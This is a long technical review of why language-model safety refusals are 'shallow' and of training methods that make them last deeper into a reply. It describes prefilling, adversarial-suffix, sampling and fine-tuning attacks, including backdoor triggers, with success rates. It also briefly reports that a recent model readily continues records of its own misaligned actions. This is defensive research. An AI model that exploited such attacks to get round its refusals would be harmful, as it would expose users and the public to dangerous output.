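# Making safety refusals last beyond the first tokens, and whether this passes from a small model to a large one

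## Why refusals sit in the first few tokens, and how one model's training can pass to another

Shallow safety alignment is a weakness in which a large language model's safety training changes its predictions mainly at the first few tokens of a reply. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model predicts one at a time. A shallowly aligned model usually refuses a harmful request because its reply nearly always opens with words like "I cannot". If something makes the reply open differently, the model may go on to give the harmful answer. A model with deep safety alignment can return to a refusal even after its reply has begun harmfully.

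In separate work, researchers study how to transfer a small model's alignment to a large one, so that developers can do the careful safety work once, on a model that is cheap to train. If a developer has taught the small model to keep refusing past the first few tokens, does the large model learn this too, or does it learn only the opening words of a refusal?

### How a model writes, and what alignment changes

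A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. Write x for the user's request and y for a reply with tokens y₁, y₂, … up to y_T. The probability of the whole reply is then a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

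In ordinary generation, the model never revises a token it has produced. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts everything after it.

A base model, which has only been pretrained on a large body of text, continues text plausibly and has no settled habit of refusing. Developers then align it, usually with a mix of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the model's weights to raise the probability of each token in a set of example replies. In preference training, they use judgments about which of two replies is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate reward model on those judgments, uses it to score replies the language model generates, and adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the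 rejected one, without a separate reward model.

To see where alignment has changed a model, researchers compare its next-token distribution with the base model's at each position. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over all tokens v

The KL divergence between P and Q is zero when the two distributions are identical. If P gives one token 90% and another 10%, while Q gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76 using natural logarithms.

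### The diagnosis of 2024

The terms "shallow" and "deep" safety alignment come from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, small open models from Meta and Google. They took their requests from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each output was harmful. These models are long out of date, so the numbers below are historical and no guide to how a current model behaves.

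The aligned models usually opened their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then tested the base models, which had received no safety training, by starting their replies with a refusal and leaving the weights unchanged. The Llama base model normally gave harmful output on 68.6% of the instructions, but only on 2.1% when its reply started with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, and a model learns that pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore succeed through a shortcut, by teaching the model to produce the opening and relying on what it already learned to finish the reply.

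That shows the shortcut exists. To test whether real alignment training had used it, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to all 330 instructions. They fed those answers to both the aligned and the base model and measured the KL divergence between the models' next-token distributions at each position. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The divergence reflects everything chat training teaches, not only safety, which if anything makes the models' closeness at later positions more striking.

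The behavioural check is the harmful-opening test, which the papers call prefilling. The tester supplies the first k tokens of a harmful reply and the model has to continue. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the judge finds the output harmful. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was near zero with no opening supplied, 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. Most of the increase came with the first five tokens, and the rate rose little after ten. This is roughly the pattern to expect if safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

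Qi and colleagues give a small example that explains how a model can look safe on paper and still fail this test. Take a harmful reply h and split its probability into two factors, one for the first token and one for all the rest:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

In the extreme case, training sets the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never produces the harmful reply on its own, and testing with requests alone reveals no problem. Now suppose the base model has factors of 0.5 and 0.8, which give the reply a probability of 0.4. If training cuts the first factor to 0.0001, that probability drops to 0.00008, which looks like a 5,000-fold improvement. But if someone supplies the first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.8, the same as before safety training. Deep alignment means keeping the probability of the remaining harmful text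 low given any first k tokens of it, for every k or at least for every k up to some large value.

An attacker can exploit this without directly controlling the reply. In an adversarial suffix attack, a program searches for a string of characters to append to the request. The search usually aims only to make the reply start with something like "Sure, here is", because the rest of the answer tends to follow. A cruder attack varies sampling settings, such as the temperature, and draws many replies until one does not open with a refusal. On the HEx-PHI instructions, the suffix attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 36.5% of the time and the sampling attack 54.9%. Qi and colleagues also link shallow alignment to how easily a little fine-tuning removes a model's refusals.

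Other groups had already noticed that alignment changes early tokens most, and that aligned and base models grow more alike as a reply gets longer. Qi and colleagues linked that pattern to a family of known attacks and turned it into a training goal.

### Why training leaves the later tokens alone

Neither of the standard methods accounts for how far into a reply a refusal must hold. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, who don't begin giving bomb-making instructions and then refuse, so the training data has no examples of a refusal after a harmful opening. In RLHF, the reward model scores replies that the language model itself has written. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to correct what comes next. If it opens harmfully once in ten thousand tries, ten thousand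 samples give about one such chance. The obvious remedy is to write the missing cases by hand. These recovery examples consist of a harmful request, the start of a harmful reply, and then a refusal.

These explanations concern missing data. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer another that would hold even when the training data contains long, complete refusals. It starts from autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue whatever it is in the middle of. Formally, they assume that for every request and reply in the alignment data, and for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives the reply's actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. Under this assumption, the base model can already predict the rest of a refusal after the first few words.

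A model learns little from fine-tuning on tokens it already predicts confidently. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the correct token, and the push on that token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The push therefore shrinks from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this, showing that past position t_c, the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the model's weights stays below a constant times √(2ε). The gradient determines the direction and strength of each change to the weights during training. The learning signal therefore comes mostly from the tokens that start the refusal.

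Their theorem uses induction to extend this from one training step to many. The first step barely changes the late predictions, so the model stays nearly as confident there and the next step's late gradient is small as well. For a fixed number of steps of plain gradient descent, on either the supervised or the DPO loss, the aligned model's late predictions stay within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. The result also requires a small enough learning rate, logits that respond to the weights at a bounded rate, and bounds on the loss gradient and certain second derivatives. For DPO, the argument covers both the preferred refusal and the rejected harmful reply, since late tokens in both are predictable to the base model.

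Measurements on real models support a softer version of the assumption. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, and recorded the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each actual next token. For both refusals and harmful responses, this probability rose sharply after the opening positions, then settled around 0.5 rather than near 1. The researchers point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where several wordings would do equally well, and call the result a soft analogue of the assumption. This is reasonable as intuition but too weak for the theorem. Substituting ε = 0.5 into the bound makes √(2ε) equal 1, and the relevant softmax term is below 1 for any distribution, so the guarantee is empty. The theorem also relies heavily on its learning-rate condition, which caps the total distance the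 weights can move during training.

I think the theorem is a plausible mechanism with partial support. Direct measurements of gradients during safety training would help test it, but Lyu and colleagues report probabilities instead. Qi and colleagues did plot gradients by token position and found them much larger at the first tokens. However, they were fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful answers, which is the reverse of safety training.

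If models simply continue the branch they are on, a harmful fragment should work anywhere in a reply, not just at the opening. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting a refusal off at a random point, inserting a short harmful span, and letting the model continue. The attack success rate was above 75% for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model from 2024. They counted an attack as successful when none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. This criterion is lenient because it also counts rambling or evasive text, so these rates are not directly comparable with the GPT-4 judgments above. Still, a model can abandon a refusal well after starting it, so the number of tokens from the start of the reply is an incomplete measure of how robust a refusal is.

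All of this concerns a model's output probabilities rather than what happens inside the network. Some accounts hold that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, classes these accounts as hypotheses tied to particular models and interventions.

### Current models and who may start their replies

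Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports on a test similar to the harmful-opening test in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that it released in June 2026, the company ran about 2,900 automated investigations. In each, an investigator model probed the model under test, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10 on dozens of traits. One trait, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", measures how badly the model behaves after the investigator writes whole harmful turns into the conversation as if the model had produced them.

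Mythos 5 scored about the same as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes it as "somewhat more vulnerable" to such attacks than other recent Claude models. Anthropic and, in separate testing, the UK AI Security Institute also found that Mythos 5 more readily continues a supplied record in which it appears to have taken misaligned actions on its own initiative. Anthropic did not consider this behavior fully new or actively dangerous. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but had minor regressions on prefill.

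So scale and newer training have not eliminated the weakness, and a model can get better at refusing requests while getting worse on this kind of test. I would not conclude more than that, because the scores are averages on a judge's scale and cannot be compared with Llama-2's 57%, and because a whole invented turn leaves the model free to start its next reply afresh. Ordinary refusals also do not improve steadily from one release to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that when no opening was supplied, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

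Anthropic regards the original technique, in which someone writes an incomplete turn for the model to finish, as the more powerful one, but access to it has narrowed. In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that a Claude interface let users begin the model's reply, which Anthropic offered as a way to steer it better. Anthropic says this option is "not generally available to external users" from Claude Opus 4.6 onward. A later restriction applies to the conversation's history. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, programmers who use Claude Fable 5.2 through its interface can no longer edit the context around a thinking block, the record of the model's reasoning, during a multi-turn conversation. Anthropic says the rule is meant to prevent distillation, the training of other models on Claude's output, but it presumably also makes forging the conversation's history harder.

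Closing the interface protects users of a hosted model from one route of attack, but it doesn't protect models whose weights are public, since whoever runs such a model decides how its replies start. It also doesn't stop suffixes or repeated sampling, which produce a bad opening without anyone typing it. Hosted products have other protections, such as external classifiers, which diverted requests to Opus 4.8 in over half of the conversations when Anthropic tested Fable 5 for misuse with them switched on. But these protections are outside the model, so a model that has to be safe by itself must be trained to refuse at every position where an answer could turn harmful.

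### The log-ratio, or how two models make a reward

To pass alignment from a small model to a large one, a developer needs to isolate what alignment changed. The standard method is to compare the small model with its reference model, the version from before the alignment step. The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability after alignment to its probability before. It is positive for replies that alignment made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. Under the usual objective of preference training, the log-ratio is also an implicit reward.

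That objective asks for high reward without much drift from the reference model:

maximise over p: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_ref(· | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to request x, the average E runs over replies that the model p writes, and β is a positive number that sets the price of drifting. The KL divergence is itself an average over the same replies, so both terms fit under one:

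E[ r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ) ] = −β · E[ log p(y | x) − log( p_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The expression p_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward replies. These tilted values do not sum to 1. Call their sum over all replies Z(x) and divide by it, and the result is a proper distribution, p*:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

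In terms of p*, the whole objective becomes −β · KL( p ‖ p* ) + β log Z(x). The second part does not depend on p. The first is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best possible model. Taking logarithms of its definition gives the identity:

log( p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The log-ratio equals the reward divided by β, minus a constant that depends only on the request. For two replies to the same request, the constant cancels, so the difference in log-ratio equals the difference in reward divided by β. Because of this cancellation, DPO needs no separate reward model.

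The identity also works in reverse. For any aligned model and any reference model that gives every reply some probability, we can define the reward as β times their log-ratio. Z(x) is then 1, and the aligned model is the exact optimum for that reward, however its developers trained it. This is why the reward is also commonly called an implicit reward. It may not reflect good judgment, because it includes any mistakes made in the alignment step.

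A developer can apply the log-ratio to a large model in two ways. A logit shift adds each candidate token's log-ratio, computed from the small models, to the large model's score for that token during generation, and leaves the large model's weights unchanged. The developer can instead use the log-ratio as a training signal, which changes the large model's weights, so the small models are no longer needed after training.

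How much of a small model's alignment passes to a large one at each position depends on the size of the log-ratio between the aligned small model and its reference. A reply's probability is a product over tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. At any position, the KL divergence of the aligned model from its reference is that token's log-ratio averaged over the aligned model's next-token probabilities. The KL curve that Qi and colleagues used to diagnose shallow alignment therefore also shows how much there is to transfer at each position, at least when the base model is the reference. For a shallowly aligned small model, the curve is nearly zero after the first few tokens. Where a small model predicts just what it predicted before alignment, its log-ratio contains no refusal to transfer. This argument follows from the definitions and no experiment supports it, but it is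 hard to see a way around it. Giving a large model deep refusals by this route therefore requires a small model that already has them.

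## Training on examples that recover after a harmful opening

Ordinary safety data lacks replies that have already gone wrong, and recovery examples supply them. Qi and colleagues built theirs from triplets (x, h, r), where x is a harmful request, h a harmful reply and r a refusal. Standard safety training raises p(r | x), the probability of the refusal straight after the request. Their version also raises the probability of the refusal after the first k tokens of h:

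minimise over p: α · E[ −log p(r | x, h₁ … h_k) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

In the second term, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the answer the model gave before this training, so the term trains the model to keep its ordinary behaviour. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. They set k to 0 half the time, which gives a plain refusal, and otherwise pick k uniformly at random from the whole numbers 1 to 100.

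The loss counts only the refusal's tokens, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful openings. In the examples, a harmful answer breaks off mid-step and "I cannot fulfill your request" follows with no transition. This abrupt switch makes the examples effective because a model in the middle of a harmful answer gives the refusal's first word, "I", very little probability. Fine-tuning therefore strongly increases that probability, at a position where normal safety training has almost no effect.

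The safety set had only 256 triplets. Most of the requests came from an earlier collection of red-teaming prompts, which testers had written to provoke harmful output, and none overlapped with the test sets. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy that the researchers had jailbroken by fine-tuning wrote the harmful replies. The harmless instructions came from Alpaca, a public dataset, and the original model wrote the answers. Each batch mixed 16 safety examples with 64 harmless ones, so ten passes through the triplets took 160 updates. Meta's alignment data is not public, so Qi and colleagues had to apply this training to the finished chat model. They consider this inferior to including recovery examples in alignment from the start.

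### What recovery training fixed

On the harmful-opening test, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five supplied tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at the later positions of harmful replies, so the log-ratio there now contains a signal to transfer. A different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote the test openings, so the trained model was not just reacting to the style of its training data. But forty tokens is well within the trained range of 100, and the test did not cover longer openings.

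The gains were smaller against adversarial suffixes. Their success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the HEx-PHI instructions and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. These figures average the three most successful of ten attack runs, so they lean towards the worst case. The success rate of repeated sampling with varied settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI. General helpfulness declined slightly. The win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, went from 51.8% to 49.5%. A model trained to break off mid-answer might well be prone to over-refusal (refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones), which AlpacaEval is not designed to detect.

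An attacker who could fine-tune the recovery-trained model could still remove its refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the original model's attack success rate was 88.9% and the recovery-trained model's was 55.2%. With a backdoor, where the data teaches the model to comply only when a secret phrase appears, the rates were 90.9% and 80.0%. Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage to the recovery-trained model than to the original. Training on dialogue summaries raised the original model's rate to 23.4%, but the recovery-trained model's to only 2.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that safety may have several kinds of depth, including how well it survives later training. Their recovery examples improved this only partly, though they greatly improved how far into a response safety lasts.

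### Suppressing harmful text without writing recoveries

Two later methods aim to change the model at late positions without showing it any recoveries. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) start from the view that safety training doesn't finish shifting the model away from the base model at later positions, because the training signal weakens there. To find where the shift is unfinished, they look for base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives more probability than the aligned model does. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words rather than harmful content.

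The number of base-favoured tokens is a questionable gauge of incomplete learning. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever two models' distributions differ, some tokens must be base-favoured. If alignment had not changed the distribution at a position, there would be none. On harmful prompts, Bach and colleagues' own counts fall from about 45 at the first positions to about 35 after the fifteenth, and the KL divergence falls too. This pattern fits a measure of how much alignment changed better than a measure of how much it left undone.

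Their first experiment is informative even so. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the score of each base-favoured token in proportion to the gap between the two models:

new score(v) = score(v) − α · ( base score(v) − aligned score(v) )

This exaggerates the changes alignment had already made. With four harmful tokens supplied, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. The KL divergence between this model and its base was about 1.8 early in the reply and about 0.5 later on, so the later change was weak but present. For transfer, this suggests that a developer could partly compensate for a small model's shallow alignment by multiplying its log-ratio instead of copying it unchanged. The evidence for this is weak because, after four supplied tokens, the first token the model generates is the fifth,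 which is still close to where alignment acts most strongly.

Running two models at once takes a lot of compute, so Bach and colleagues then trained the effect into the weights. The student model imitates a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which enlarges the aligned model's departure from its base by a fifth. Training also penalises the squared scores of the 100 tokens the base model favours most, using 330 harmful request–reply pairs. The harmless data are mathematics problems.

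They tested the result on 384 AdvBench requests, each with a short compliant opening, and had people judge the replies. The attack success rate fell from 23.0% to 0.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen-3-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B, the last two being models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The harmful share of replies after harmless fine-tuning also fell on all four, for instance from 25.3% to 12.3% on Llama-3.1. (The paper labels this measure a "Harmfulness Rejection Rate", but lower values are better.)

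The paper compares the method with recovery training only on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the results were similar. The rates were 0.5% against 0.8% on harmful openings, 0.4% against 1.6% on adversarial suffixes, with wide error bars, and 4.4% for both after harmless fine-tuning. This gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate method on that model. A comparison would have been more useful on the newer models, where the starting rates were much higher. It is also unclear whether the penalty works as intended. Penalising the square of a score pulls the score towards zero, which does not necessarily make the token less likely. The paper reports that tokens favoured by the base model became more frequent after training, and counts this as confirmation.

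The other approach orders the examples in preference training from easy to hard. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO on pairs of a safe and an unsafe reply. To score each pair's difficulty, they had the model answer the request before training and measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe reply or the unsafe one. Pairs where it already leaned towards the safe reply counted as easy. Training ran in three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, the pool of eligible pairs grew roughly with the square root of elapsed time, quickly at first and then more slowly. After each stage, the current model became the new reference model.

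They began with versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which someone had stripped the safeguards, so nearly all the safety behaviour came from this training. To see how deep it went, they took 200 unsafe replies and measured the suppression of each token:

suppression(t) = log p_before(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁) − log p_after(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁)

This is the token's log-ratio with the sign reversed. Over positions 20 to 100, it averaged 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the curriculum. On average (geometric mean), standard DPO made each token of the unsafe reply about 27 times less likely than before, and the curriculum made each about 8,000 times less likely.

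Despite these very large changes, the models still often gave in. When testers supplied a harmful opening, the attack success rate was 29.1% for LLaMA-3-8B, 23.5% for Qwen3-8B and 15.3% for Yi-1.5-9B, compared with 41.6%, 60.0% and 34.2% after standard DPO. The curriculum helped a good deal, but hardly in proportion to the suppression. Suppression lowers the probability of one particular wording. That probability may have gone to a refusal, to another harmful sentence or to nonsense, and the measure does not distinguish between these. A recovery example specifies where the probability should go. Transfer therefore requires a log-ratio that is positive on the words that begin a refusal, as well as strongly negative on harmful text.

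Some of the added suppression may also come from the moving reference. DPO penalizes the model for drifting from its reference, and each new stage resets that penalty to zero, so the model can end up much further from where it began. Both parts of the method seem to matter. On Qwen3-8B, an earlier method that updated the reference but shuffled the pairs within each stage reached 43.0% on harmful openings, and the growing pool with a fixed reference reached 44.6%. Combining the growing pool with an updated reference gave the 23.5%. The curriculum kept over-refusal near zero on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and changed scores on two general benchmarks by at most about three points.

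### Recovering from the middle of a reply

All these tests supply the harmful text at the beginning. As Lyu and colleagues showed, a model can also turn harmful well after it has started to refuse, and they argue that training should cover that case too. Their method looks for the worst position in each training example. It samples 32 positions along a refusal, considers a harmful span at each one, and scores how the current model would go on:

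margin = average log p(harmful continuation) − average log p(best of four short refusals)

Both averages are per token. A high margin means the model strongly favours continuing the harmful response over starting to refuse. The method selects the position with the highest margin and trains the model to give the full refusal from there, while also training it as usual on harmless instructions. This position can change as the model improves, so the method keeps updating its selection.

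Lyu and colleagues compared this with recovery training on openings, using Qi and colleagues' 256 triplets for both. The table gives attack success rates (%) for harmful spans of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Model | Further training | Opening, 25 | Opening, 100 | Mid-refusal, 25 | Mid-refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Plain refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Recovery from openings | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
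| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Recovery from worst position | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Recovery from openings | 1.3 | 29.0 | 18.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Recovery from worst position | 1.6 | 23.1 | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Recovery from openings | 7.1 | 22.6 | 13.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Recovery from worst position | 13.8 | 29.2 | 0.3 | 6.6 |

Qi and colleagues gave their model extra safety data as well as examples of recovery, and either might have helped. The first row is a control for the extra data. More training on plain refusals to the same requests left the model highly vulnerable, so the benefit comes from the harmful openings in the examples.

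Worst-position training clearly beats training on ordinary recovery examples when harm begins mid-refusal. When the response opens with harmful text, it does about as well on Llama-2, somewhat better on Llama-3.1 for long openings, and five to seven points worse on Gemma-2 at every length tested. The two kinds of recovery overlap but are distinct skills, and a developer would probably want to train both. Lyu and colleagues also report that worst-position training cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes on Llama-2 from 34.5% to 2.5%, but they compared it with the untouched chat model, so the figure does not show an advantage over ordinary recovery examples. Neither of their baselines placed harmful spans at random positions, so the benefit may come from varying the position, with the search for the worst one adding little.

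Models trained to recover from harmful openings do so less reliably as the openings get longer. Lyu and colleagues fixed the training openings at 50 tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues had varied them up to 100. On Llama-3.1, the attack success rate was 4.2% for 50-token openings and 20.6% for 75-token ones, which suggests the protection runs out soon after the trained length. With worst-position training, which also used 50-token spans, the rate rose more slowly, to 10.9% at 75 tokens.

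Depth counted from the start of the reply is easy to test, and the shallow models did differ from their base models mainly at the start. Training on openings alone also cut mid-refusal success on Llama-2 from 76.6% to 18.4% for short spans, so what the model learned was not tied to one position. But token count is a proxy for what the model has just been writing. A model thirty tokens into a refusal is at the same depth as one thirty tokens into a harmful answer, though their situations are very different, and a curve averaged over harmful replies describes only the second.

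Lyu and colleagues' margin is closer to the right quantity because it compares harm with refusal given the actual text so far, at any point in the reply. Its weakness, shared with Kumar and colleagues' suppression measure, is that it depends on one sample harmful continuation and a handful of refusals. A fuller measure would be the probability that the model finishes harmlessly from a given partial reply, over all the ways it might continue. Estimating that requires sampling many continuations from many partial replies, which is roughly what a harmful-opening test does when testers vary both where the harmful text begins and how long it is.

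The same applies to transfer. A small model can pass on a recovery only if its log-ratio is higher for refusal than for compliance in the partial replies that the large model reaches. Some of those replies will start safely and become harmful later, and training the small model only on harmful openings does not directly cover them.

### Safety checks learned in pretraining

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, teach the model to check its text at regular intervals, so the method doesn't depend on counting from the start. They split each pretraining document into segments of at most about 100 words, cutting between sentences where possible. A small classifier labels each segment safe or unsafe, and the label goes into the document directly after the segment. An end-of-text marker follows each unsafe label, so the model learns to stop there. Fine-tuning replies get the same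 labels, plus one at the start that judges the user's request.

They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, then tested them by starting their replies with the first 20 characters of a harmful one. A judge model found unsafe compliance in 64.2% of cases for a model trained without these labels, which the researchers call reflections. Adding reflections only in pretraining did not help (65.5%). Adding them only in fine-tuning lowered the rate to 17.7%, and adding them in both stages lowered it to 7.5%. Most of the benefit comes from fine-tuning, but adding reflections in pretraining as well more than halves the remaining rate. One reason seems to be that the model trained with both is better at recognizing unsafe responses. It caught 91.2% of them in a classification test, compared with 80.4% for the model with reflections only in fine-tuning.

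Twenty characters is only a few tokens, so this is a mild test of depth. The case for depth rests more on the design, because the model keeps checking its reply however long the reply gets. The spacing of the checks mattered in a smaller model of 360 million parameters, where unsafe compliance was 21.2% with segments of 100 words, 27.0% with 200 and 39.4% with 300, but 33.0% with 1,000. The drawback is that the model produces some harmful text before it stops. In the examples Li and colleagues print, it finishes a phrase or a sentence of the harmful answer before it labels the text unsafe and ends the reply.

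Their fine-tuning data also included recovery examples like Qi and colleagues'. If the model without reflections was also trained on them, as the description of a single final dataset implies, its 64.2% result suggests they helped little. Qi and colleagues concentrated their examples in a short extra training run for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas here the examples were part of a large general mixture for a much smaller model. Either difference could explain the gap, and the 2024 recipe may not work as well in every training pipeline.

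Li and colleagues also argue against relying on cleaner pretraining data. Using texts about invented drugs and symptoms, they removed every text that named a harmful outcome and then a drug that causes it, but kept texts that named the drug first. A model trained on the remaining texts could still work out which drugs cause a harmful outcome. When testers supplied an opening word or marker, it answered 30.6% of harmful questions, compared with 7.6% for a model trained on the same data with reflections. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes prevented this, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from about 73% to 54%.

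Here too, fine-tuning can weaken the protection. A developer that controls fine-tuning can mix a few of its own examples into the customer's data and force each reply to begin with a reflection. With both measures, attack success was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7.0% after harmful fine-tuning. Without these measures, which a developer cannot enforce on a model whose weights are public, the rates were 20.8% and 79.5%.

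Pretraining reflections also complicate transfer, though this follows from the definition of the log-ratio and not from an experiment. If the reference is the small model's own base model, and that base model already checks its text, the log-ratio omits part of this behavior, and a large model that receives only the log-ratio would miss that part. Recovery examples added during alignment avoid this problem if the reference is a version of the small model from before that training.

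## Reset tokens and other ways to interrupt a harmful reply

A model trained on recovery examples can refuse partway through a harmful reply, but the harmful text stays on the user's screen. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to withdraw it by writing a reset token, a special token that never appears in normal text. The serving software, which runs the model and passes its output to the user, then discards everything up to and including that token, so the user sees only what follows.

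### Teaching a model to reset

Training uses harmful requests x, each with a safe reply y⁺ and an unsafe reply y⁻. An unsafe reply may open harmlessly, so the researchers cut it at random points and run a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, on each fragment until it labels one unsafe. This fragment, u, has to be long enough to contain something recognisably harmful, but using the whole reply would teach the model to reset only after wasting many tokens.

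Supervised fine-tuning then minimises this loss:

loss = −E[ log p(reset, y⁺ | x, u) ] − E[ log p(y⁺ | x) ]

The term with u trains the model to reset and answer safely after an unsafe fragment. As in recovery training, the loss doesn't train the model to write the harmful text. The other term is for ordinary safety training.

Preference training with DPO follows. To encourage useful resets, one kind of pair uses "u, reset, y⁺" as the preferred reply and the full unsafe reply y⁻ as the rejected one. To discourage needless resets, another kind uses the plain safe reply y⁺ as the preferred reply and rejects a version that starts the same way, resets and then gives y⁻. Both replies in a pair begin with the same fragment, so its terms cancel when DPO compares their log-ratios. The comparison therefore starts where one reply resets and the other continues, and the model gets no reward for writing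 u at this stage either.

In these pairs, the rejected reset always leads to harmful text, so none of them penalises a reset from one safe reply to another. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention pairs that would do this, but did not try them.

### What resetting changed

The researchers trained the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 12,260 general conversation pairs and 1,367 safety pairs. The baselines used the same data without resets. The table shows results on 1,033 harmful prompts, in percent.

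| Model | Training | Violations, baseline | Violations, with resets | Replies with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised only | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised, then preference | 5.2 | 1.5 | 49.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Supervised only | 10.6 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Supervised, then preference | 10.8 | 6.1 | 60.6 |

Nearly all of the benefit came with preference training. Llama Guard 2 both chose the training fragments and graded the replies, so the results may favour the resetting models somewhat.

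After preference training, Llama reset on half the prompts, although its baseline gave a harmful reply to only about one in twenty, so most of those resets probably discarded safe text. In one example, the model refuses, resets and refuses again. The missing type of preference pair may partly explain this. On these prompts, resetting delayed the first useful token by about a second and lowered throughput by about 12%. Lowering the reset token's score by 5 removed most of the delay and throughput loss at a similar level of safety, while lowering it by 20 doubled the violation rate. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

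Supervised training taught Llama to reset after harmful text that someone else supplied, but this carried over poorly to harmful text it wrote itself. On the harmful-opening test, the supervised-only Llama reset in 66.7% of cases, and the attack success rate was 25.2%, compared with 85.6% for its baseline. It gave harmful replies to 4.8% of ordinary harmful prompts and reset on only 0.2% of them.

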